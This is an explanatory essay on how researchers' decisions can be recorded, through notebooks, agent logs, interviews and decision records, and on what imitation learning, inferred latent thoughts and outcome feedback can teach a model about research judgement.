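An AI agent's log includes its failed attempts because software saves every step. Human researchers leave much less complete records. To learn from their decisions, someone has to reconstruct those decisions from records kept for other purposes, ask the researchers, or persuade them to write down each decision as they make it.

### Laboratory notebooks

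In 1931 the biochemist Hans Krebs and a medical student, Kurt Henseleit, began giving different substances to slices of rat liver to find out how the liver makes urea. In November they found that adding ornithine, an amino acid, along with ammonia greatly increased the output of urea. By the following spring Krebs had worked out that the liver uses ornithine and regenerates it in a cycle. The historian Frederic Holmes later reconstructed this work almost day by day from Krebs's notebooks.

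Krebs's notebooks preserve the order of his experiments, including ones that led nowhere, but they consist mostly of quantities and readings and rarely explain why he tried one substance and not another. Holmes had to work out the reasons from the order of the experiments, what Krebs could have read at the time, and interviews with Krebs more than forty years later. Herbert Simon and Deepak Kulkarni then used Holmes's reconstruction to write KEKADA, a program that proposes experiments and follows up any result that differs from its prediction. It produced a sequence of experiments much like Krebs's. Krebs may have handled surprises in the same way, but a program with different rules might also have produced that sequence.

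Michael Faraday's diary has more than 16,000 numbered entries, which include guesses and sketches as well as results. But a notebook mainly records what someone did, and an idea that a researcher considers and rejects on the way to work never gets an entry. Notebooks are therefore a poor source on which problems researchers turned down, though a good one on how they pursued an anomaly. Companies have also used notebooks as evidence in patent disputes, which encourages researchers to record exact dates but probably not frank doubts.

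### Open collaborations and AI logs

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project by inviting readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns unavoidable patterns in high-dimensional grids. He asked them to post half-formed ideas. In just over five weeks, 27 people posted about 800 substantive comments and found a proof. Anyone can read the comments and see which objection made people change direction.

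Such a record can be useful even when the project fails. A later Polymath project worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem in 2010 and stalled. When Terence Tao solved the problem in 2015, he used a reduction that the project's participants had found.

Polymath comments contain much less about choosing problems, because Gowers had picked the first problem and suggested an approach before anyone joined. Participants could also think in private and post only the ideas that held up, and people who dislike being wrong in public presumably didn't take part.

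Researchers who work with AI agents produce similar records without planning to. They have to type instructions they might once have kept in their heads, such as "ignore that error", "rerun the test on less data" or "go back to Tuesday's version". The log can also preserve the code and results the researcher was looking at.

But these logs are often ambiguous. A researcher who accepts an agent's suggestion may have judged it sound or may have been in a hurry, and one who ignores it need not give a reason. The suggestions also affect which options the researcher considers, so someone studying the log cannot easily separate the researcher's taste from the agent's influence. The log also omits work at the bench and conversations over lunch.

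### Whether people know their own reasons

Asking researchers for their reasons may leave many of these gaps unfilled, because their answers can be unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot tell what caused their own judgements.

One of their examples comes from the psychologist Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he wandered around the room, and they typically thought of this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Before giving some people the real hint, Maier gave them a useless one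 by twirling a weight on a cord. They all said the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had.

In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a reason often supply a theory about what would plausibly influence someone in their situation. Such answers are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. This is a serious problem for anyone interviewing scientists, who can easily supply respectable reasons for their choices. Someone who chose a problem because a friend was working on it might sincerely say they chose it for its importance. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong,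 and that people might do better if interrupted during a task.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what you ask and when. People can report what they are attending to or were attending to a moment ago. If you ask about something they never attended to, they have to guess. Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked people why they had acted, asked them after a delay, or asked how they would have behaved under different conditions.

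Thinking aloud avoids these problems, because people say what is on their minds as they work without trying to explain it. In one card-sorting experiment cited by Ericsson and Simon, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also point out that in Maier's study, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint.

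Their account also implies that thinking aloud can miss parts of research taste, because people stop attending to a step once they have practised it until it is automatic, and so cannot report it. Chess grandmasters thinking aloud tend to leave out the information that leads them straight to a move. A recording of Jocelyn Bell reading her charts might have caught her saying that a trace looked odd, but probably not what made it look odd.

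Asking for explanations can also change the behaviour you want to record. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which thinking aloud did not affect performance when people only voiced their thoughts, but improved it when they also had to explain them. A researcher who must justify every choice may therefore choose better than usual, and the record would then make ordinary practice look better than it is.

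For a long time few people followed up the original dispute. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, although their article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies.

Newer evidence is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen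 all their choices, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

Those participants were given a list of attributes, but a researcher choosing a problem has no such list, and part of the skill is noticing which attributes matter. Still, the experiment suggests that people can say which attributes they weighed if they have just weighed them consciously.

### Expert systems and the bottleneck

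Expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from specialists, were the first large attempt to extract experts' judgement for machines. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. One of its roughly 500 rules was that if a patient had a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, there was suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale up to 1) that the bacteria were *Bacteroides*.

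To test whether an organism was *Bacteroides*, MYCIN worked backwards from the rules with that conclusion, looking for other rules that could establish their conditions. When no rule could help, it prompted the doctor for the information. The team obtained the rules by discussing cases with physicians. They then ran the program on new cases, asked the physicians what was wrong with its advice, and changed the rules.

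In a 1979 test, eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had recommended them. They rated the treatments recommended by the computer program MYCIN acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for those of five Stanford specialists. Physicians had evidently put a good deal of their judgement into words, at least when they had specific cases to correct.

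William Clancey tried to teach students with the rules and found them less useful for this purpose. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, but it did not mention that the drug can damage developing teeth and bones. Someone needs to know this reason to judge when an infection is dangerous enough to break the rule.

Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of Stanford's work on expert systems, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building them. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain why it was slow. Builders had to learn about a field, choose experts, question them, encode the answers, look for gaps and contradictions, and repeat the process. They had to gather specialised knowledge afresh for every field.

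Choosing the experts was difficult. The best were often too busy, and some disliked talking about their work. Seniority was a poor guide to skill, and experts might be unwilling to contradict each other. Their expertise showed mainly in rare cases, where textbook rules gave little help, so a builder could collect hundreds of sound rules for routine cases and still miss the skills that distinguished the expert.

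### Interviews about one decision

Klein and MacGregor recommended asking experts about particular events. In the critical decision method, an expert recalls a real, unusual incident that called for their judgement, and the interviewer goes back through it with prepared questions about what they noticed and decided. The interviewer gets a list of cues and an account of how the expert's view of the situation changed and how they made each decision. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, the technique came out of a project with fire commanders. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* identifies 41 cues from interviews with thirty experienced firefighters in Britain and Nigeria. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor report that interviewers have also used the method with design engineers and computer programmers.

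A scientist asked "How do you know when to drop a project?" will probably answer with a maxim. An interviewer could instead ask about the last project the scientist dropped, with the notebook and emails from its final month open on the table. They could ask what the scientist saw each week, what the scientist expected to happen next and what a student would have missed. The documents should help with the delay that worried Ericsson and Simon, though they cannot restore forgotten thoughts. Scientists will also tend to pick dramatic incidents, so the interviewer might do better to choose some from the notebook at random.

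According to Klein's theory of expertise, experienced people often recognise a situation as a familiar type and act on the first option that seems workable, without comparing it with others. This could make their decisions harder to record, because when asked which alternatives they considered, they may invent some to be helpful.

Language models could make interviewing cheaper. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built with the company Kunumi, that asks employees what the columns in a data table mean and follows up when they refer it to a colleague. In 864 simulations, it recovered the full description 94.9% of the time. But language models played all the employees, and the missing knowledge was mostly facts that somebody could state. An automatic interviewer may be good value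 for collecting this kind of relational knowledge, but the simulations did not test whether it could draw out a scientist's judgement.

### Inferring experts' rules from what they do

Another way around the bottleneck is to collect examples of experts' behaviour and have a model work out the rules. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutoring for young children. Each example contained a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

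They gave 320 examples to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking probing questions. They compared these steps with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

Cho and colleagues tested the guidance in two ways. GPT-4o used it to reply to 122 new mistakes, and groups of about 90 novices used it to reply to five mistakes each. GPT-4o then scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. It also scored its own replies from 0 to 10 on how human they sounded.

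| Guidance | Gain in GPT-4o's score over no guidance | Novices' shortfall against experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing examples | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Steps inferred from examples, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Steps inferred from examples, any number | 0.72 | −0.09 |

With the unrestricted steps, novices scored about as well as the experts. GPT-4o's scores agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors (rank correlation 0.71), though less well on usefulness (0.54). Two newer models from Anthropic gave similar results, but an older, weaker one did better with the interview steps.

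The paper's title overstates its results. The inferred steps scored higher than the interview steps mainly on caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either test. Ordinary web pages of tips on correcting students scored about as well overall as the inferred steps but lower on usefulness.

The interview framework was also a weak baseline. It lists types of error, about ten strategies and about ten intentions, but gives no advice on when to use each. The experts might have given better guidance if someone had asked them for a checklist. When GPT-4o had to fit its own guidance into three steps, novices did no better with it than with the interview version. Nobody measured whether the pupils learned more.

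The method should carry over best to research decisions that are frequent and easy to describe. In the meetings Dunbar recorded, a few laboratories produced hundreds of unexpected results, so someone could show the same result to a student and an experienced scientist and record what each would do next. Choosing a problem is much harder to study this way. A scientist may do it only a dozen times in a career, and in the tutoring study, steps inferred from a few examples gave poor and unstable results. The choice can also depend on everything the scientist knows about the field.

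### Writing the decision down before the result

A decision record is a short entry that a researcher makes before knowing how a choice will turn out. The timing matters because people misremember what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who used a group discussion to change students' opinions on school busing and then asked them to recall their original views. Although the students knew that the experimenters could check their answers, those who had favoured busing recalled, on average, having opposed it. A researcher who has seen a result could likewise misremember having expected it.

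Suppose a student notices that untreated cells on one plate have grown more slowly than usual. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry, written before the repeat |
|---|---|
| Situation | Untreated cells on plate 6 grew 15% slower than usual. Readings and photograph attached. |
| Options considered | Ignore it; repeat with fresh growth medium; try a different incubator. |
| Choice and reason | Repeat with fresh medium. The bottle has been open for two months, and the test takes two days. |
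| Forecast | 70% chance that growth returns to normal. |
| Condition for stopping | Stop if growth is normal in two repeats. If it is still slow after four working days, show the group before spending more time. |

The student adds the result later, without editing the original entry. The form should allow "none" under options, since an experienced researcher may have acted on the first idea that came to mind. The question should be about what the researcher noticed, because researchers asked to justify a decision may answer with the kind of plausible theory that Nisbett and Wilson described. A voice note may work better than typing. Ericsson and Simon cite a study in which people who wrote down their ideas seemed to censor them more than people who spoke.

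Researchers will tend to make an entry only when they feel they are deciding something, and continuing a project rarely feels like a decision. Software could also prompt them every two weeks to record why they are continuing and what would make them stop. These entries would be especially useful for studying dead ends.

Forecasts can be used to check a researcher's judgement, but only if there are enough of them. If a well-calibrated researcher makes 20 independent forecasts at 70%, usually 10 to 18 will come true. A researcher whose 70% forecasts come true only 55% of the time would average 11, so 20 forecasts could easily be too few to reveal the overconfidence. With 200 forecasts, the well-calibrated researcher would usually get about 127 to 153 right, and the overconfident one would average 110. At five minutes each, 200 forecasts take about 17 hours. One person will never choose that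 many research problems, so a study of problem choice would have to pool records from many researchers or ask for forecasts about intermediate steps.

Preregistration, in which researchers post their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, already records some of these decisions. Cho and colleagues preregistered their study. But a preregistered plan usually starts from a question already chosen and need not mention the ones the researchers rejected. Decision records would contain ideas that competitors could use, and a researcher whose supervisor read every entry might make safe forecasts and vague promises about when to stop. Keeping the entries private until the project ends would reduce both problems.

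The stated reason is the least trustworthy part of the record, because the student may be wrong about why fresh medium seemed the best thing to try. The reading from plate 6, the choice, the forecast and the result do not depend on introspection, so someone learning from the record can use them even if the reason is wrong.

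## Teaching by imitation

Students have long learned research judgement by working beside people who have it. Several large studies have tried to measure what students gain from this. A model trained to copy researchers' recorded decisions could learn some of the same things, but students also learn from being corrected and from running experiments that fail.

### Students of future prizewinners

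The best mentors attract the best students, so a mentor whose students do well may have taught them very little. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to account for this using the records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors who were similar on eleven measures, such as field, citations, number of students and university rank. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize and the others did not. Ma and colleagues reasoned that the future prizewinner already had a skill that the record did not yet show. They counted only the prizewinner's students who had graduated before the prize, since the prize would attract stronger applicants.

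Students of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After adjustment for other differences, including the students' own citations and co-authors, these ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4, and the figure for the academy was only just statistically significant. (Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), an article from Uzzi's business school, puts the advantage in becoming a "superstar" at almost six times. That is close to the unadjusted ratio of 5.4. The adjusted one is 1.5.)

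Ma and colleagues infer that these mentors passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to select problems and frame questions, though they did not measure it. They point out that students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Students who had mainly learned facts about the mentor's subject should do best by staying in it, so those who left must have learned something that also applied to other topics.

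This is suggestive, but the regressions show the advantage of leaving among students in general, not specifically among students of future prizewinners. Prize committees may just prefer original topics, regardless of how the scientist found them.

### Whether the students were different to begin with

Matching mentors on their records works only if students choose mentors by those records. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* describes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. Most had chosen their academic mentor quite selectively, and many had worked under another laureate, generally before either had won. By reading a scientist's papers closely or spending an afternoon in the laboratory, a student with good taste may be able to recognize good taste in the scientist years before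 a prize committee does, and none of the eleven measures would capture that.

Ma and colleagues checked whether the two sets of students were equally talented. Both sets got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and a sample with IQ scores from Mensa showed no significant difference. The IQ comparison is a weak test, because Mensa admits only people with very high scores. For about ten years after graduating, students of the future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the others, and then overtook them, so they were evidently not just stronger all round. But a student who prefers slow, ambitious problems would show the same citation pattern whether they learned that preference from the mentor or chose the mentor because of it.

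An exceptional student may also help the mentor win a prize by doing some of the work it recognizes. A mentor who has won a prize can also nominate former students for others. Ma and colleagues found nearly the same unadjusted ratios for students who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize. The mentor's fame is therefore unlikely to have helped these students get started, but it could have helped them later.

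Roberta Sinatra, who studies social systems with large datasets and was not involved in the study, told Chemistry World that with these controls the results make sense as "hidden know-how" passing from mentor to protégé. That probably explains part of the results, but the study can't establish how much. An experiment that randomly assigned doctoral students to mentors could, but nobody is likely to run one.

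### Staying close or moving away

Other studies disagree about whether leaving the mentor's topics helps a scientist's career. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues followed 11,289 American biomedical scientists who trained between 1985 and 2009 and later ran their own laboratories. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's got more funding early on. According to a summary by HKU Business School, they also had more publications and citations over their first ten independent years. The team compared advisers of different status and fields of different maturity, and concluded that the benefit came mainly from tacit knowledge, not the adviser's reputation.

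Ma and colleagues take success away from the mentor's topics as a sign of tacit knowledge, while the team that studied funding takes success close to those topics as a sign of the same thing. Both could be right. The funding study covers the first ten years of independence, when researchers who already know how to make their adviser's methods work have a head start. Ma and colleagues looked at prizes and academy membership, which mostly come later and reward people for opening up something new. Still, because tacit knowledge is being used to explain opposite results, the explanation needs more direct evidence than either team has.

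Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, find that students who moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics had the most long-term impact. The researchers used about half a million mentorship records from chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and identified each pair's topics by looking at which of the pair's papers other authors cited together. The most-cited fifth of students usually kept some of the mentor's topics and added new ones, and tended to take up subjects the mentor had worked on less.

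Trainees can also learn from more than one mentor. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018), Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues studied 18,856 life scientists who had one mentor as graduate students and another as postdoctoral researchers. Trainees were more likely to go on to train others if their two mentors worked on dissimilar topics and their own papers resembled both mentors' work. Selection may partly explain this result too, since combining two fields takes some ability.

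These studies suggest caution about what to train a model to copy. A student who left the mentor's topics had at best learned how the mentor would approach a problem the mentor had never faced, since the student was no longer choosing the same problems.

### What a student gets besides an example

Undergraduates mostly do experiments that a teacher has arranged to work. In *Doctoring Uncertainty* (2001), the sociologists Sara Delamont and Paul Atkinson describe how doctoral students in laboratory and field sciences are shocked when their own experiments repeatedly fail. The students gradually learn that failure is normal, and that getting a technique to work takes craft skills that written instructions do not supply. They also learn to leave the failures out when they write up their results, so later students will be shocked in the same way.

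Students learn partly by watching other people. A student who sees an experienced colleague calmly repeat an experiment after three failures learns how much failure to expect. Students also learn a lot by proposing a next step and hearing the supervisor's objections. Sometimes they ignore the advice and understand why it was good only after losing a month of work. The Glasgow physicists who measured the Q of sapphire copied their Russian visitor's technique, but they also experimented on their own between his visits.

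Apprenticeship combines imitation with correction and feedback on outcomes, and the mentorship studies measure their combined effect. Even if future prizewinners do pass on research taste, a student might not have been able to learn it from a recording of them at work.

### What an imitating model learns

In machine imitation learning, the developer collects pairs of a context *c* (the model's input) and the action *a* that the expert took. Training adjusts the model to make the expert's actions as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log *p*(*a* | *c*) over all the pairs.

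Suppose that in 100 situations that look identical in the records, researchers repeated the experiment 70 times and moved on 30 times. A model that gives repeating a probability of 70% gets an average log score of −0.61. A model that gives it 90% scores slightly better on the 70 repeats but much worse on the other 30, for an average of −0.76. The best score comes from matching the researchers' frequencies exactly. The model therefore learns what researchers do, including how often they disagree, but not which of them were right.

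By imitating researchers, a model can learn a great deal that nobody has stated. If researchers tend to distrust results from old reagents, and the records include the reagent's age, a model can pick up the habit even if every researcher would deny having it. Imitation can teach a habit as long as the habit affects what researchers do and the records include whatever it depends on.

### A cue that is missing from the record

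Suppose an expert uses a cue to decide whether to continue or drop each project, perhaps how a colleague reacts to the latest data. The cue is right 80% of the time, and it leads the expert to continue half the projects and drop the other half. The record contains the data and the decision but not the cue, and nothing else in it shows what the cue was.

Suppose a model is trained to imitate an expert who continued 500 of 1,000 research projects and dropped the other 500, and the records show no difference between the two groups. The model's best prediction is a 50% probability for each action. Choosing at random, it matches the expert's decision about half the time. Records of a million more such projects would only make the 50% estimate more precise. The model is a perfect imitator in the sense that no other model with the same records could predict the expert better.

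If someone adds the cue to the record, the model can copy the expert exactly and is right 80% of the time. Partial evidence also helps, such as a message that agrees with the cue 90% of the time and contains no other information about the project.

| What the record shows | Model that copies the expert's frequencies | Model that always takes the likelier action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the cue | 50% right | 50% right |
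| A message that agrees with the cue 90% of the time | 69% right | 74% right |
| The cue itself | 80% right | 80% right |

Even an imperfect trace recovers most of the expert's advantage, so patchy decision records are still worth having.

Experts' written reasons cause a further problem when the records leave out what the experts saw. If the records often say "the trace looked odd, so I stopped", a model trained on them learns to write that sentence about as often as the experts did, even when it has no trace to look at. It then gives an expert-sounding explanation for a decision that is effectively random.

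### Small mistakes that lead somewhere unfamiliar

A model can also copy an expert almost perfectly at each step and still do badly on a long project. The expert's records cover only the situations the expert got into. If the model makes a mistake the expert would not have made, it may end up in a situation the records don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. If an imitator makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step on the expert's path, its total loss over *T* steps can grow in proportion to *T*²*ε*. In ordinary prediction, where one mistake does not affect the next case, the loss grows in proportion to *Tε*.

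If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step and can always recover, it will average 0.1 wrong steps in a 100-step project and 0.2 in a 200-step one. If it instead gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it will average about 5 wrong steps in the shorter project and 19 in the longer one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the total.

Logs of careful researchers' work contain plenty of good analysis but few examples of recovering from mistakes. For example, a careful researcher rarely mislabels a column in a data file, so the logs contain few cases of someone noticing strange averages and tracing them back to a bad label. A model trained on those logs might treat the strange averages as a finding and plan the next ten experiments around them. People make this worse by deleting their false starts before sharing their logs.

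The worst case is not inevitable, because many research mistakes are easy to undo and messy records show people recovering from them. Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, also worked out a remedy. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the developer adds those answers to the training data. This is close to what a supervisor does with a student. Both take a lot of an expert's time, because the expert has to look at the learner's mistakes, which no archive of the expert's own work contains.

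### Copying a symptom of the decision

Too much information in the record can also mislead an imitator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so a model may learn to brake only when the light is on. That model would never brake, because the light comes on only after braking starts. In the paper's experiments with simple video games and control tasks, models performed worse when their input also included the demonstrator's previous action.

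Research records contain many effects of decisions that a model could mistake for their causes. For example, a scientist who has privately lost faith in a project stops ordering supplies for it some weeks before formally dropping it. A model trained on these records could learn that projects end because the orders stop. If that model were put in charge of a project, it would keep ordering supplies and treat its own orders as a reason to continue.

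A model is even more likely to learn the shortcut of repeating past decisions. Suppose every project in a set of logs has twenty weekly reviews, and the researcher decides to continue at the first nineteen and stop at the last. A model that has learned only to continue will predict 95% of these decisions correctly but never end a project. Its developer might overlook this failure because the accuracy is so high.

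More records from the same people would not help, because the symptom and the decision always occur together in them. Separating the two requires information beyond the original demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues trained a model that could rely on different subsets of its inputs, then found out which subset was right by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the model play and checking its score.

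### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

Perhaps a good enough reader can infer what papers leave out, so it isn't necessarily lost. When a paper reports an odd control experiment, a scientist can usually guess what concern prompted it. A language model may be able to do the same, since it has been trained on far more papers than any scientist has read.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They split mathematical web pages into short passages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out the background knowledge and reasoning that each passage left unstated. They then trained a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on the passages and these "latent thoughts", training it to produce the thoughts from the text and the text from the thoughts. At test time, the model could write its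 own thoughts before answering.

| Training material | Score on MATH, a set of competition problems |
|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated many times | 5.7% |
| A much larger set of pages, without repetition | 11.2% |
| Pages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4% |
| The original pages with latent thoughts | 25.4% |

The jump from 5.7% to 25.4% overstates what the model learned from the pages, since GPT-4o-mini already knew a good deal of mathematics. The rewritten pages are a fairer comparison because they were also made with GPT-4o-mini's help, and training on the latent thoughts still scored six percentage points higher. In another experiment, the model started with a small supply of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and then wrote its own. It drafted four candidates for each passage and tended to keep those that were plausible on their own and made the passage easier to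 predict. Retraining on these thoughts improved its MATH scores for three rounds, so its gains did not come only from a stronger model.

Mathematics suits this method unusually well. When a proof skips steps, there are few ways to fill the gap, and any valid one will teach the reader something. A research decision could have many more possible histories behind it. From the pulsar paper's sentence about what "was noticed", a model could infer that somebody had been reading the charts, but not that Bell then recorded nothing for weeks. Many other histories would explain the sentence equally well, and the test that Ruan and colleagues used selects for a good explanation, which may not be the true one. Nisbett and Wilson found that people asked for their reasons also often give plausible explanations that may not be true.

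Hindsight is a worse problem, because the model that writes the thoughts has already read the passage they are supposed to lead to. This is harmless in a proof, but in a story of discovery it produces a scientist who follows up an anomaly for reasons that happen to point to the right answer. A learner would conclude that real anomalies are easier to recognise than they are. A developer could reduce this problem by hiding the later part of the paper from the model while it writes the thoughts, but then nothing would keep them close to what the researchers were thinking.

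Ruan and colleagues suspect that the thoughts in their method, which each explain one short passage, are too narrow in scope to capture the planning behind something like a research paper. The method can probably recover reasons that leave traces in the text, such as why a team ran a certain control, but the reasons for rejecting a problem that never became a paper leave none.

### When a copy beats the people it copies

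An imitator can be better than everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence* by training small models to predict the next move in online chess games between players below a certain rating. They gave the models only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. A model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage can expect to score more than nine points out of ten.

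The models did this only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues prove that it then cannot beat the best expert, provided that all the experts face the same situations equally often. Its play is an average of theirs, which cannot be better than the best of them. Near zero, the model always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

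Suppose many researchers face much the same anomaly, and 40% choose the best next test while the rest split evenly among three worse ones. A model that chooses each test as often as the researchers do will pick the best one 40% of the time, while a model that always chooses the most common test will pick it every time. But if 45% of researchers choose the best test and the other 55% all choose the same worse one, the first model is right 45% of the time and the second is always wrong.

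Voting therefore removes errors that people make independently but reinforces the ones they share. This fits the chess results, in which a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat them, apparently because their play was less varied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes such slips.

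A vote can even help the imitator beat the expert in the hidden-cue example, if the record contains a better cue that the expert never looks at. Suppose this cue is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the expert's. The expert, who is right 80% of the time, will agree with it 74% of the time, because both are usually right. A model that always takes the likelier action will therefore follow the recorded cue and be right 90% of the time. Adding the expert's own cue to the record would lower the model's accuracy to 80%, because it could then copy the expert exactly.

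Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work by inventing a world of fictional facts and training models on text from simulated experts who each knew only some of them. They describe three ways for a model to do better than its sources:

- *Denoising* is the majority vote. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly.
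- *Selection* means relying on whoever knows the subject. Even when each expert knew 1% of the facts, a model trained on enough of them was nearly always right, provided that they wrote mostly about what they knew.
- *Generalisation* means combining facts that no single expert had together. This was much harder. The model answered 34% of such questions, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

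These conditions suit some research skills better than others. Scientists who misdiagnose a common laboratory fault probably do so in different ways, so a model trained on enough of their diagnoses might diagnose it better than most of them. Imitation works less well for learning about dead ends, because the people who know most about why an approach fails have given it up, and they seldom publish.

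Imitation is a problem for choosing research questions because scientists tend to share the same caution. Most of the links between chemicals that Foster and colleagues counted were already known. A model that always chose the most probable strategy would never try a new link, so it would be more cautious than the scientists it learned from. Sampling strategies in proportion to how often scientists use them would only make the model as bold as the scientists.

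Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could have devised. Abreu and colleagues likewise exclude the discovery of new skills from their scheme. Their combined facts come closest to such discovery, but an expert had already written down each half of the answer.

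## How much outcomes can teach

Researchers can learn from the outcomes of their decisions to correct mistakes they would copy if they only imitated others. But they learn little if the results arrive years later or depend as much on luck as on judgement, and both are true of some research decisions.

### When experience improves judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how badly professionals' intuitions can mislead them. Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions often work very well. Kahneman and Klein report in their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they expected to disagree about expertise but mostly agreed.

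They trust an expert's intuition under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that signs the expert could notice have a stable relationship with what happens next. The expert also needs long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A burning building usually shows signs before it collapses, and a commander who has attended hundreds of fires can learn them. Share prices fail the first condition because they already reflect any public information that would predict them. A trader with thirty years' experience may therefore have learned nothing about which shares will rise. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions develops only under particular conditions.

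Experts cannot tell from their own confidence whether their judgments are accurate. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted performance, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

People can also be expert in one part of a job and not in another. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging routine figures such as unpaid bills but much worse at judging signs of fraud. A scientist may correctly identify faulty equipment every week and feel just as sure, with far less reason, about which project will matter in ten years.

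Even some routine research decisions seem hard to improve through experience. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experts in research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various studies should have. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly, though they knew the relevant rules. A likely reason is that a study with too few participants produces a null result or a fluke, and neither looks like it was caused by a small sample.

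### Learning the wrong lesson

In the early twentieth century, a New York doctor became known for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid and was always right, because he was carrying the disease from patient to patient on his hands. He got clear and fairly quick feedback, and from it he wrongly concluded that he could detect the disease early.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce the idea of a *wicked* learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* one, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can connect it to what they did. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases a person learns from with the cases where they later apply the lesson. The two sets of cases differ only by chance in a kind environment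 but systematically in a wicked one, where seeing more cases may not help.

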